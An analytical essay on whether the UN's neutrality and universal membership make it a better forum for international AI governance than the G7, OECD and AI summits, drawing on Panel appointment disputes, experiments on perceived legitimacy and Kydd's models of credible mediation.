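# The United Nations and Smaller Forums in AI Governance: Neutrality, Universal Membership and Trust

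## The forums and the argument for the UN

The United Nations (UN), founded in 1945, has 193 member states. Since 2023 its leaders have tried to make it a main venue for the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the rules, standards and shared information that governments use to try to steer the technology across borders. The Group of Seven (G7), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a series of AI summits work on the same subject with far fewer countries. Supporters of a leading role for the UN argue that states trust it because it is neutral and leaves no country out, and that this trust could make them compete less over AI. Others prefer the smaller bodies because they think those bodies get more done.

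The main difference between the forums is who may join. A body has universal membership when every state may take part on formally equal terms. A small forum selects its members by wealth, region or shared outlook. Researchers often call it a club, and UN documents use the word "plurilateral". The more familiar word "multilateral" can describe both kinds of forum. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses the political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition of multilateralism as coordination among three or more states according to general principles of conduct. Both the G7 and the UN meet this definition.

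### The UN and its two AI bodies

Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN budget. The Security Council can bind states, because the UN Charter obliges every member to carry out its decisions on peace and security, but it does not treat them equally. It has only fifteen members, and five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have permanent seats and can each veto any substantive decision. China and the United States are also the two leading AI powers. The Secretariat, the UN's staff, is led by the Secretary-General, António Guterres since 2017. It convenes meetings, drafts documents and gives advice, but it cannot make rules for states.

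The UN's present work on AI began in the Secretariat in October 2023, when Guterres convened a group of outside experts, who served in a personal capacity. Their final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. The experts also considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. UN members took up the panel and the dialogue that September in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, and on 26 August 2025 the Assembly created both bodies without a vote. The founding text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which diplomats cite as resolution 79/325.

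The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, as it did by a vote in 2026. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement. The Panel publishes an annual summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Assembly asked for a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but is not meant to tell governments how to respond.

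The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, where governments talk with companies, academics and civil society groups. It does not negotiate treaties. Two ambassadors, one from a developed and one from a developing country, co-chair it and write a summary. Governments do not negotiate the summary's wording, and Global Partners Digital's guide for campaigners, *UN AI Governance*, says this lowers its political weight. The second Dialogue will go beyond discussion, because its co-chairs must consult governments in order to "agree on common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

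The Assembly also set limits on both bodies. Neither may deal with military AI, although military advantage is one thing rival states hope to gain from the technology. The Secretariat must support them from existing resources and voluntary donations. The Assembly may decide their future at its 2027–28 session, so neither is permanent yet.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, under Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the UN's official page for the meeting, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. All UN members had the right to attend, but about thirty did not. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

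### The G7, the OECD and the AI summits

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its leaders' agreements are political promises. The country that holds the chair for the year sets the agenda, hosts the leaders and can invite whom it likes. France, chair in 2026, brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners, and at the June summit in Évian it held a working lunch for the leaders and technology executives. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the companies France invited.

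The G7's main work on advanced AI is the Hiroshima Process, which began in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. It produced voluntary guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Under a later reporting framework, which the G7 updated in May 2026, companies publish accounts of how they manage the risks.

The OECD, based in Paris, has 38 member states, mostly rich democracies. Unlike the G7, it has a large permanent staff that collects data and drafts standards. It also runs the reporting for the Hiroshima Process. Its 2019 AI Principles were the first that governments agreed among themselves. They are not binding, and countries outside the OECD may adhere to them.

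The AI summits have no fixed membership. The United Kingdom invited governments and companies to the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and meetings followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each host chooses the theme and the guests, and governments can choose whether to sign the closing declaration. The summits are small forums only in a loose sense, because they reach well beyond the G7's circle. China, for example, signed the Bletchley Park declaration. But a country still needs an invitation to attend.

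Two newer groups are each centred on a great power. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

### The argument, premise by premise

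The case for the UN starts from two properties, neutrality and universal membership, and ends in a claim about what small forums lack. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. The UN is neutral: it takes no side in a dispute between its members.
2. A neutral body helps rivals trust each other. Trust here is a state's belief, strong enough to act on, that another state will do what it says.
3. That trust lowers competition over AI.
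4. Universal membership makes decisions legitimate, in that governments and the public accept the body's right to take them.
5. States follow legitimate decisions.
6. Small forums cannot supply these things.

Advocates rarely state all six premises together, and they argue for some at much greater length than others. The premises do not all depend on one another. Someone can think the UN is hopelessly biased and still believe that a rule backed by 193 governments will have wider influence than one backed by seven. If the sixth premise is false, the UN may not be needed, even if it has every virtue its advocates see in it.

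Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies, states the first premise most plainly. In the foreword to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), she says the agency's mission is to offer "a neutral, global platform" for AI. The High-level Advisory Body made a narrower claim, that the UN could be a "uniquely trusted" safe harbour where researchers compare findings. Scientists may well trust the UN in this role even if its member states trust it much less. Not everyone at the UN likes the word "neutral". Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, spoke to reporters at the opening in Geneva about online disinformation that could prepare the way for genocide, and warned against "hiding behind so-called neutrality", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue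 on AI Governance*.

The High-level Advisory Body and the political scientist Allan Dafoe give different accounts of how a neutral body could produce trust. The Advisory Body argues that governments form false pictures of each other's work when scientists in different countries exchange little. A panel under the UN could correct these errors by pooling what is known, including from countries and companies that would otherwise stay apart. Dafoe, whom Natorski quotes, argued in 2019 that a shared organisation lets states "signal sincere commitment" to developing AI for common benefit. A scientific report can help a government learn how capable its rival's systems are, but not what the rival intends to do with them.

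The advocates' least developed claim is that trust would reduce competition. The High-level Advisory Body held that governance must be global to build trust and avert "AI arms races". It came closest to explaining how when it proposed a global fund for AI, writing that working together on AI capacity "leads to habits of cooperation and mitigates geopolitical competition". But the fund is for countries that lack computing power, data and skills, not the countries in the race. Tammsaar told Kawamori (2026), in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, that the developers of the most advanced systems are "basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China. Habits of cooperation formed in other countries would have to spread to those two to reduce the competition between them.

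Advocates of the UN are most comfortable arguing from its legitimacy. The advisory body called the UN "far from perfect" but placed its hopes in the legitimacy that comes from the organization's "unique inclusiveness", together with its basis in international law. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) of New York University's Center on International Cooperation argue that the UN's comparative advantage is "legitimacy through inclusion and universality", and that without the UN the rules would reflect the balance of power among the few states and firms that have the technology. López told the reporters in Geneva that "an inclusive and universal platform" like the UN can make a difference, and that many states had been eager to have a say at last.

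These phrases rest on a count that the advisory body made in 2024. It checked which states had endorsed each of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, from the OECD principles of 2019 to the declaration of ministers in Seoul. It found that 118 states had endorsed none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 states in the group of Western European and other states had endorsed at least one. Only the G7 members had endorsed all seven, but this means little, since one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers that no other country could have endorsed. The figure of 118 is more reliable, but it predates the summits in Paris and New Delhi. Camelli and de Mooij still gave it in the present tense in January 2026.

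On the fifth premise, that states follow legitimate decisions, the advisory body said that if governments ever draw red lines for AI, perhaps comparable to the ban on human cloning, those lines will be enforceable only with "global buy-in to the norm" and monitoring of compliance. This makes wide acceptance necessary, but the premise requires it to be closer to sufficient. The governments and organisations that the advisory body consulted were wary of the harder functions, such as verification and enforcement. They said that treaty obligations would have to come first, and that the case for giving such functions to an institution had not yet been made.

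In an interview for ITU's *July in Geneva brings critical global AI conversations*, Tammsaar argued that many discussions of AI governance are under way but that without the UN's reach "there is no place where all this would come together". One reply is that small-forum initiatives such as the OECD principles and the Hiroshima Process are open to countries outside the founding group. The High-level Advisory Body doubted that this openness would bring representation and legitimacy quickly or widely enough, given how fast AI is spreading. But it granted that selectivity is "understandable" early on, when governments are still experimenting with rules and disagree about them. On this reading, the sixth premise is about timing, and small forums may be suitable only in the early stages of AI governance.

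The argument for smaller forums starts from the same concentration of power. The Panel's first report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, puts about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. On this view, if so few states can build the most advanced systems, only a few need to agree on how to build them safely. A handful of capable governments can meet at short notice. They can also commit to more that they would not have done anyway, because the text does not have to suit 193 governments. Supporters of the UN concede part of this. Camelli and de Mooij accept that the OECD and the G7 "can move faster on technical standards", and Baerbock told reporters in Geneva that front-runners need not wait for every member state to agree, since progress on climate and human rights had also depended on alliances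 of states that moved ahead together. However, the argument from capability supports a small group that includes both the United States and China, and China is not in the G7.

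## What neutrality means and how far the UN has it

People often call the UN neutral when they mean that it applies its rules evenly, that no government gives it orders, or that every country belongs to it. A body can have one of these properties without the others. The first premise of the case for the UN, that it is neutral, may therefore be true of one part of the organisation and false of another.

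### Four properties that come apart

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works on both sides of wars, is the usual example of neutrality in the sense of taking no side. No state belongs to it, and all members of its governing assembly are Swiss citizens. Warring governments still let it visit their prisoners, partly because it does not declare which of them is in the right.

Impartiality means applying the same rule to every member, whoever it hurts. A court is impartial if it would have ruled the same way with the parties' names swapped, even though its ruling favours one side. Impartiality can therefore conflict with neutrality. Suppose two countries promise to test their AI systems for dangerous abilities and only one does so. An impartial inspector would name the country that broke its promise, but a strictly neutral one would not.

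Independence means being able to act without instructions from any state, company or donor. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, has nearly every state as a member, and those governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, call this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. Universal membership reduces independence in this case because every member has a say in the text.

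China's World AI Cooperation Organization shows that membership can be open while one state leads. China proposed the organization and hosts it. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, the ministry reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). By that month the organization had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

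The founders of the Shanghai-based AI governance body include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, and it stands outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Its agreement nonetheless endorses the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said in June that all parties were welcome (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026).

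A body can invite every country to join and still not be neutral. A government that distrusts China gains little reassurance from a seat in an organisation that China leads. But a body's origins do not prove that it is biased. The United States did more than any other country to design the UN, hosts its headquarters and owes the largest share of its regular budget, yet the General Assembly has often voted against American wishes. The new organisation's neutrality will depend more on its voting rules, how it chooses its head and who funds it than on where it is based.

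### The Secretariat, the Security Council and the Assembly

The Secretariat has the strongest claim to neutrality of any UN organ. Article 100 of the Charter forbids the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside authority, and it obliges member states not to try to influence them. Strictly speaking, this is a duty of independence rather than neutrality, so the Secretary-General is free to take positions that some members oppose. Guterres has repeatedly called for a legal ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*.

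Western governments have worried that Chinese officials who lead UN agencies would not stay neutral. Arias and Hulvey (2024), in *China's Leadership of IOs*, tested this fear on 200 people who had worked for international organisations (IOs). They told each participant that the head of the organisation was Swiss, American or Chinese, then asked them to choose between pairs of invented aid projects. Staff who wanted to please a Chinese head should have favoured projects in Asia, in less free countries or with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created. Neither the head's nationality nor the head's openly stated priorities, such as cooperating with that bank instead of the World Bank, made a significant difference to their choices.

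Arias and Hulvey also examined 12,481 real projects at eleven UN agencies from 1988 to 2022. After an agency elected a Chinese head, the flow of projects to China's partners and rivals hardly changed. This is decent evidence that UN staff do not simply favour their chief's home country. However, it concerns aid projects, and a state that wanted influence over AI would probably try to shape technical standards and the wording of reports. The participants, recruited through LinkedIn, may also have guessed how a good international civil servant should answer.

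Governments and donors also have a less direct influence on the Secretariat through money. Many member states pay their dues late or only in part. At a United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026, Guterres described a rule that made this worse by requiring the UN to return unspent funds to its members even when the funds had never arrived. The day before, the Assembly had suspended the rule for a trial period. When dues fall short, UN bodies rely more on voluntary donations, and donors can choose what to support.

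Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that several UN entities have overlapping mandates on digital technology and compete for a shrinking pot of donations. They lobby governments for texts that enlarge their role, and they interpret procedural rules to suit themselves. UN officials who advise governments on AI may therefore have a stake in the advice they give, even though none of this obviously favours the United States over China.

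Some UN bodies also work closely with AI companies. ITU, whose head calls it a neutral platform, convened a commission on AI in July 2026, co-chaired by Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic would be members. ITU may well need the companies' knowledge, but a government that wants to restrain them has some reason to doubt the agency's independence.

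The member states did not aim to make the Security Council impartial. The veto lets each of the five permanent members exempt itself from rules that the Council enforces on others. Russia used it in February 2022 to block a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. But the veto also forces a kind of neutrality between the United States and China, since each can stop the Council from siding with the other.

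The veto also affects who leads the Secretariat. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's recommendation, so any permanent member can block a candidate. The United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and four candidates to succeed him began making their case in public sessions on 21 April. Hickok and colleagues consider the choice critical for AI governance, because much of the UN's role in it grew under Guterres.

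This procedure helps neutrality because the United States and China can each veto a candidate they find unacceptable. China has no such protection when the G7 picks its chair, nor does the United States when China's new organisation picks its head. But the procedure also weakens neutrality, because candidates have a strong reason not to offend the five governments with a veto. A Secretary-General who wants a second term has the same reason throughout the first five-year term. Article 100 forbids the Secretary-General to take instructions from governments, but it cannot remove this incentive.

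The General Assembly has universal membership, but it decides by majority and so takes sides openly. In March 2022, 141 states voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which the Security Council had been unable to condemn. Developing countries usually negotiate in the Assembly as the Group of 77 and China. This bloc, which Oweke represented, has 134 countries, more than two-thirds of the membership. American diplomats could reasonably expect the Assembly to lean towards the bloc's view of AI. But the bloc does not always vote together. Two of its members, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not support the appointment of the Panel.

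### The Panel as the hard case

The Panel needs independence more than any other part of the UN's work on AI does, because a scientific assessment is of little use to readers who suspect it serves somebody's interests. The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote.

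According to the UN meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States had asked for the vote. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank. The summary includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

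Ukraine doubted the independence of one of the Panel's forty members. The American representative objected more broadly, denying that the UN should be doing this work at all. She did not accuse the Panel of favouring China, and her objection had little to do with the members, two of whom came from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The charge of regulation does not fit the Panel well, since the Panel cannot make rules or even recommend them. But an agreed scientific account of a danger can make rules easier to adopt, so a government that wants none has a reason to object early.

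Other delegations defended the appointments. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote, and Mexico praised the balance of disciplines and regions on the list. The United Kingdom supported the Panel but said its legitimacy depended on trust in its independence. It urged the Panel's members to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them.

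The Panel does have safeguards. The United Nations' *FAQ* explains that its 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries. The Panel has a disclosure rule and a limit of two members per nationality. It also controls its own text, since its findings need no UN review or approval and its secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The scientists who write the IPCC's summaries lack this freedom.

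Oweke recalls that this freedom resulted from a dispute. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the Panel so they could give it guidance on administration and governance, and they wanted governments to have more say over nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The founding resolution left out the working methods because governments could not agree on them. In the IPCC, all member states together decide the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write and apply the equivalent rules themselves, so states have less influence, but the members are also under less outside control.

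Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, argued in July that the Panel had not yet shown its independence. Its preliminary report names its funders: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. But it gives no amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of interest by individual members. Tucker and colleagues say this is "not evidence of capture", but that it leaves readers unable to check the Panel's independence. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them.

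They also question the choice of topics. The report gives prominence to the most advanced systems and catastrophic risk, and less space to the harms of AI already in use. This emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. It may still be right, but without a published method for ranking topics, outsiders cannot tell whether it came from the evidence or from the Panel's membership. Among other remedies, Tucker and colleagues propose rules for when members must step aside, pooled funding that no single donor can direct, and a firmer separation between the Panel and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted that office to run the secretariat. It coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

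Governments agreed more readily that the Panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. These ties are less direct than employment. Someone who has put money into an AI company may also pay for research that criticises it, and a shared donor does not show that any scientist changed a finding. But outsiders cannot judge how much the ties matter without knowing who received what, which the itemised declarations that Tucker and colleagues requested in July would show.

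The UN could have adopted stricter rules. The European Union (2025) wants the experts on its AI panel to be independent of every company that provides AI systems. Before governments settled the UN Panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed choosing experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Either rule would probably have excluded the four company employees, who may have inside knowledge of the most advanced systems.

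Looser ties are hard to avoid in this field. Dignum, a co-author of the Umeå critique, sat on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both facts, so readers can take them into account. The Panel could also disclose such ties without removing any members.

The co-chairs defend the Panel mainly on the grounds that it does not recommend policy. They are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. At the briefing in July, Bengio said that policy recommendations would politicise the work and damage the members' ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribed nothing. She added that differences between nations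 had not been the hardest part, and that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. As co-chair, she has an interest in the Panel's success, but if she is right, it has passed the test that matters most for rival states. Her account does not address the worry about companies, since scientists from rival countries can share the same funders.

Leaving out recommendations does not remove every political choice. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the report's definition of AI because it puts more distance between the systems and the people who design them than earlier OECD and European Union definitions do. Salvaggio sees this as an attempt at neutrality that ends up political, because policies built on the definition may overlook developers' responsibility. As Salvaggio acknowledges,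 the report also attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, so it does not ignore developers altogether. A definition that all 40 members can accept may still suit some interests better than others.

### Whether an international organisation can look neutral, or be neutral

Neutrality can produce trust only if people believe in it. Arias and Hulvey ran a second experiment, with 533 people in Brazil and 537 in France, on how the public reacts when a citizen of a great power leads a UN body. Each participant read a short article in which the new head was Swiss, American or Chinese, then answered questions about the organisation's legitimacy. A Chinese head lowered perceived legitimacy by about nine percentage points compared with a Swiss one (ten in France and seven in Brazil). An American head lowered it by about five points overall, but the effect in Brazil alone was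 too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers had expected American leadership to matter little, but their results suggest that people dislike control by either great power. This supports the advocates' belief that neutrality has value. The results also show how easily a body can lose the appearance of neutrality, since the article described nothing the new head had done. However, the experiment measured the opinions of citizens in two countries, and governments know far more than a short article contains.

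French participants who read about a UN body with a Chinese head trusted China itself about six points more than those who read about one with a Swiss head. A great power can thus improve its own reputation by leading a UN body while lowering the body's. This gives it a reason to seek such posts even if they bring no control over projects.

Citizens also attribute political leanings to international organisations, whoever leads them. Ecker-Ehrhardt, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2024), in *Ideology and Legitimacy in Global Governance*, surveyed people in Brazil, Germany, Indonesia and the United States about the UN, the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. They asked people to place each body on a left–right scale and on a scale from liberal and environmentalist values to traditional and nationalist ones. On average, people placed the four bodies at different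 points and largely agreed on the order, though Indonesians did not distinguish between the bodies on the left–right scale.

People regarded a body as more legitimate when its perceived politics were closer to their own. In an experiment with invented organisations, researchers found strong evidence that right-wing or traditionalist leanings had this effect, and partial evidence that left-wing or liberal ones did. An American can think the UN is too left-wing without thinking that it favours China or any other member. But a government that answers to such voters may lose support if it gives the UN more power, even if the UN treats every state alike.

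The political scientist Erik Voeten argues in *Ideology and International Institutions* (2021) that multilateral institutions take positions in ideological conflicts because states use them to pull other states' policies towards their own ideological positions. Arias and Hulvey quote him as saying that an ideology includes claims about "how issues should be resolved" and "who should resolve them". Such claims benefit some parties and disadvantage others. Arias and Hulvey also cite him as saying that experts and leaders bring their own values to their posts and are rarely neutral.

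The best reply to Voeten is that rivals need a body that treats them alike in pursuing a shared purpose, even if that body has values of its own. A nuclear inspector opposes secret bombs but can still count every country's uranium in the same way. The experiment with UN staff supports this reply, since the participants judged projects in much the same way whatever their chief's nationality.

The reply depends on a shared purpose, which the United States and China do not have on AI at the UN. At the February meeting, the Group of 77 and China called for "comprehensive international frameworks" for AI, while the United States told the UN to keep to its core missions. Six months earlier, the United States had let the Assembly create the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote, so its position can change. For now, the two governments disagree about whether the UN should govern AI, and bodies that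 the UN created for that purpose cannot be neutral in the dispute. The two governments would need to agree on much less for a more limited task, such as measuring what the newest systems can do.

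## When a neutral body helps rivals trust each other

If the United States and China agreed on a UN body that both regarded as neutral, each would trust the body but would not yet have a reason to trust the other. *Building Trust in Peace Mediation*, an evidence review from the United States Institute of Peace, treats these two kinds of trust separately. It looks first at how mediators win the parties' trust, then at how they build trust between the parties.

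Trusting a neutral body helps a government trust its rival only if the body tells it something about the rival that it could not otherwise believe. The rival's own promise is not enough, because a state that planned to cheat would make the same promise. Economists call such a message "cheap talk", meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending it.

### Why states might believe a neutral body

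In *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) name centralisation (a permanent structure and staff) and independence as the advantages of a standing organisation over occasional meetings. An organisation with both can collect information for states that would not accept it from each other. Two suspicious governments would each discount the findings of the other's inspectors. A shared inspectorate could give them one set of findings. This explains why rivals might want a neutral body, but it assumes that the body's staff report what they find.

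Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, asks why powerful states seek the Security Council's approval for using force when they don't need its help. Thompson calls a body neutral when its members' interests vary widely and reflect those of the world's states as a whole, so neutrality depends on membership rather than on taking no side. The idea comes from research on the US Congress, where legislators learn more about a bill when it is supported by a committee whose members usually disagree than by one whose members already favored it. For the same reason, outsiders learn little about a war from a like-minded coalition's approval.

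Thompson describes two messages that a state sends by going through such a body. The first is to foreign leaders, about the state's intentions. To win the Council's approval, a government has to limit its aims, bargain, wait and accept scrutiny afterwards. A government with aggressive plans would be less willing to do all this, so doing it is evidence of limited aims. The second message is to foreign publics, who know little about distant conflicts and use the Council's approval as a shortcut for judging them. In a poll from January 2003, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

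The main case is the Gulf War of 1990–91. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United States worked through the Security Council, which passed twelve resolutions, before using force. Almost forty countries contributed personnel to the coalition. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Council's approval and struggled to find partners for peacekeeping and reconstruction. The contrast fits Thompson's argument, but the wars also differed in other ways. Because Iraq had just invaded a neighbour in 1990, many governments would probably have supported a response even without the Council's approval.

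The American signal in 1990 was also meant to reassure third countries, not Iraq. On AI, the rival is the government that most needs reassurance. Thompson's logic could still apply if, for example, a government let a UN body examine and delay its largest training runs, since this would hinder a government that meant to cheat. Attending a two-day Dialogue requires almost no sacrifice, so Washington and Beijing can learn very little about each other's intentions from it.

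### The mediator who only wants peace

A neutral body has its own aims, which affect what it has reason to say. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built two models of this problem. The earlier one concerns a rival's resolve (its willingness to fight), and the later one concerns the rival's sincerity.

In the model of resolve from *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003), one state holds something that another wants and does not know whether the other would fight for it. A mediator with some information about this advises the first state, which then decides how much to concede. If the mediator says the rival will not fight, the state concedes less and the risk of war rises. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will therefore always say that the rival will fight. The state knows this and ignores the advice.

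The mediator knows enough to be useful, but it has no reason to be honest when the truth makes war more likely. In Kydd's numerical illustration, its information is wrong 40 per cent of the time, yet an honest report would still move the state from even odds that the rival is serious to 60 or 40 per cent. A mediator who leans towards the state does have a reason to be honest, because it also dislikes needless concessions. It would say so if it thought the rival was bluffing, so the state can believe it when it warns that the rival is serious.

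Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia. Russia was close to Serbia, so its warning of a ground invasion was more credible to Slobodan Milošević, who accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which the threat of invasion mattered little. Kydd chose both cases to illustrate the mechanism, so they are weak evidence of how often it works.

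An agreement on AI would depend more on sincerity. A government would want to know whether its rival meant to keep its promise or to exploit everyone else's restraint. In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) models this problem with two states that each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. A trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to cheating a partner who cooperates, and an untrustworthy one prefers to cheat. Even a trustworthy state will not cooperate if it doubts its partner enough. A mediator has some evidence about both states, perhaps from an earlier dispute, and speaks to each in private.

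The mediator gains an amount ρ if both states cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the mediator's payoff is β, which may differ depending on which state does it. Its expected payoff is:

ρ × (chance that both cooperate) + β₁ × (chance that only state 1 cheats) + β₂ × (chance that only state 2 cheats)

Suppose the mediator wants only cooperation, so β₁ and β₂ are both zero. The first term is all that remains, and every reassurance increases it. The mediator will therefore vouch for both states regardless of what it knows, so neither state will learn anything from its assurances.

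Both states will believe the mediator in a single encounter only if it has a negative β for each of them, meaning that it prefers no deal to one in which either state exploits the other. Kydd calls such a mediator "exploitation averse". *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006), the published version, adds that the mediator must care about the issue, favour a moderate outcome and not find conflict too costly.

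Unlike in the model of resolve, bias does not help here. A friend of China could be honest with China about the United States, because it would not want China to be cheated. But it would want the United States to trust China whether or not China was trustworthy, so Washington would have no reason to believe its assurances. For both rivals to believe a UN body, it must therefore care about preventing cheating by either one. Being indifferent between them is not enough, so the requirement is closer to impartiality than to neutrality.

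Other models seem to contradict Kydd. Robert Rauchhaus finds that neutral mediators can be credible about resolve, while Alastair Smith and Allan Stam find that biased mediators are not credible about the parties' power. Kydd attributes the disagreement to different definitions of neutrality and bias. Rauchhaus's neutral mediator wants an outcome between the two offers and so has a stake in compromise. Smith and Stam's biased mediator does not care about the cost of war, whereas Kydd's does. All of them agree that a mediator who wants only peace is not credible.

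### What a report should change

A simple calculation can show how a report affects a government's beliefs. Suppose two rivals have promised to keep their AI training runs below a limit on computing power, and one government gives even odds that the other is complying. In 100 such situations, it would expect the rival to comply in 50 and cheat in 50.

If a body always issues a clean report, a government learns nothing from it about whether a rival is complying. Suppose the rival is complying in 50 of 100 situations and the body issues a clean report in all 100. After reading the report, the government should still see a 50% chance that the rival is complying, however much it likes the body.

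If a rival complies in 50 of 100 situations and cheats in the other 50, a body that detects cheating 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm will issue a clean report in the 50 where the rival complies and the 10 where the body misses the cheating. A clean report should therefore raise the government's belief that the rival is complying from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent (50 out of 60), and an alarm should lower it to zero. In general, if *p* is the belief before the report and *d* is the detection rate, the belief after a clean report is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)). Whether 83 per cent is enough to act on depends on what the government would lose by being wrong.

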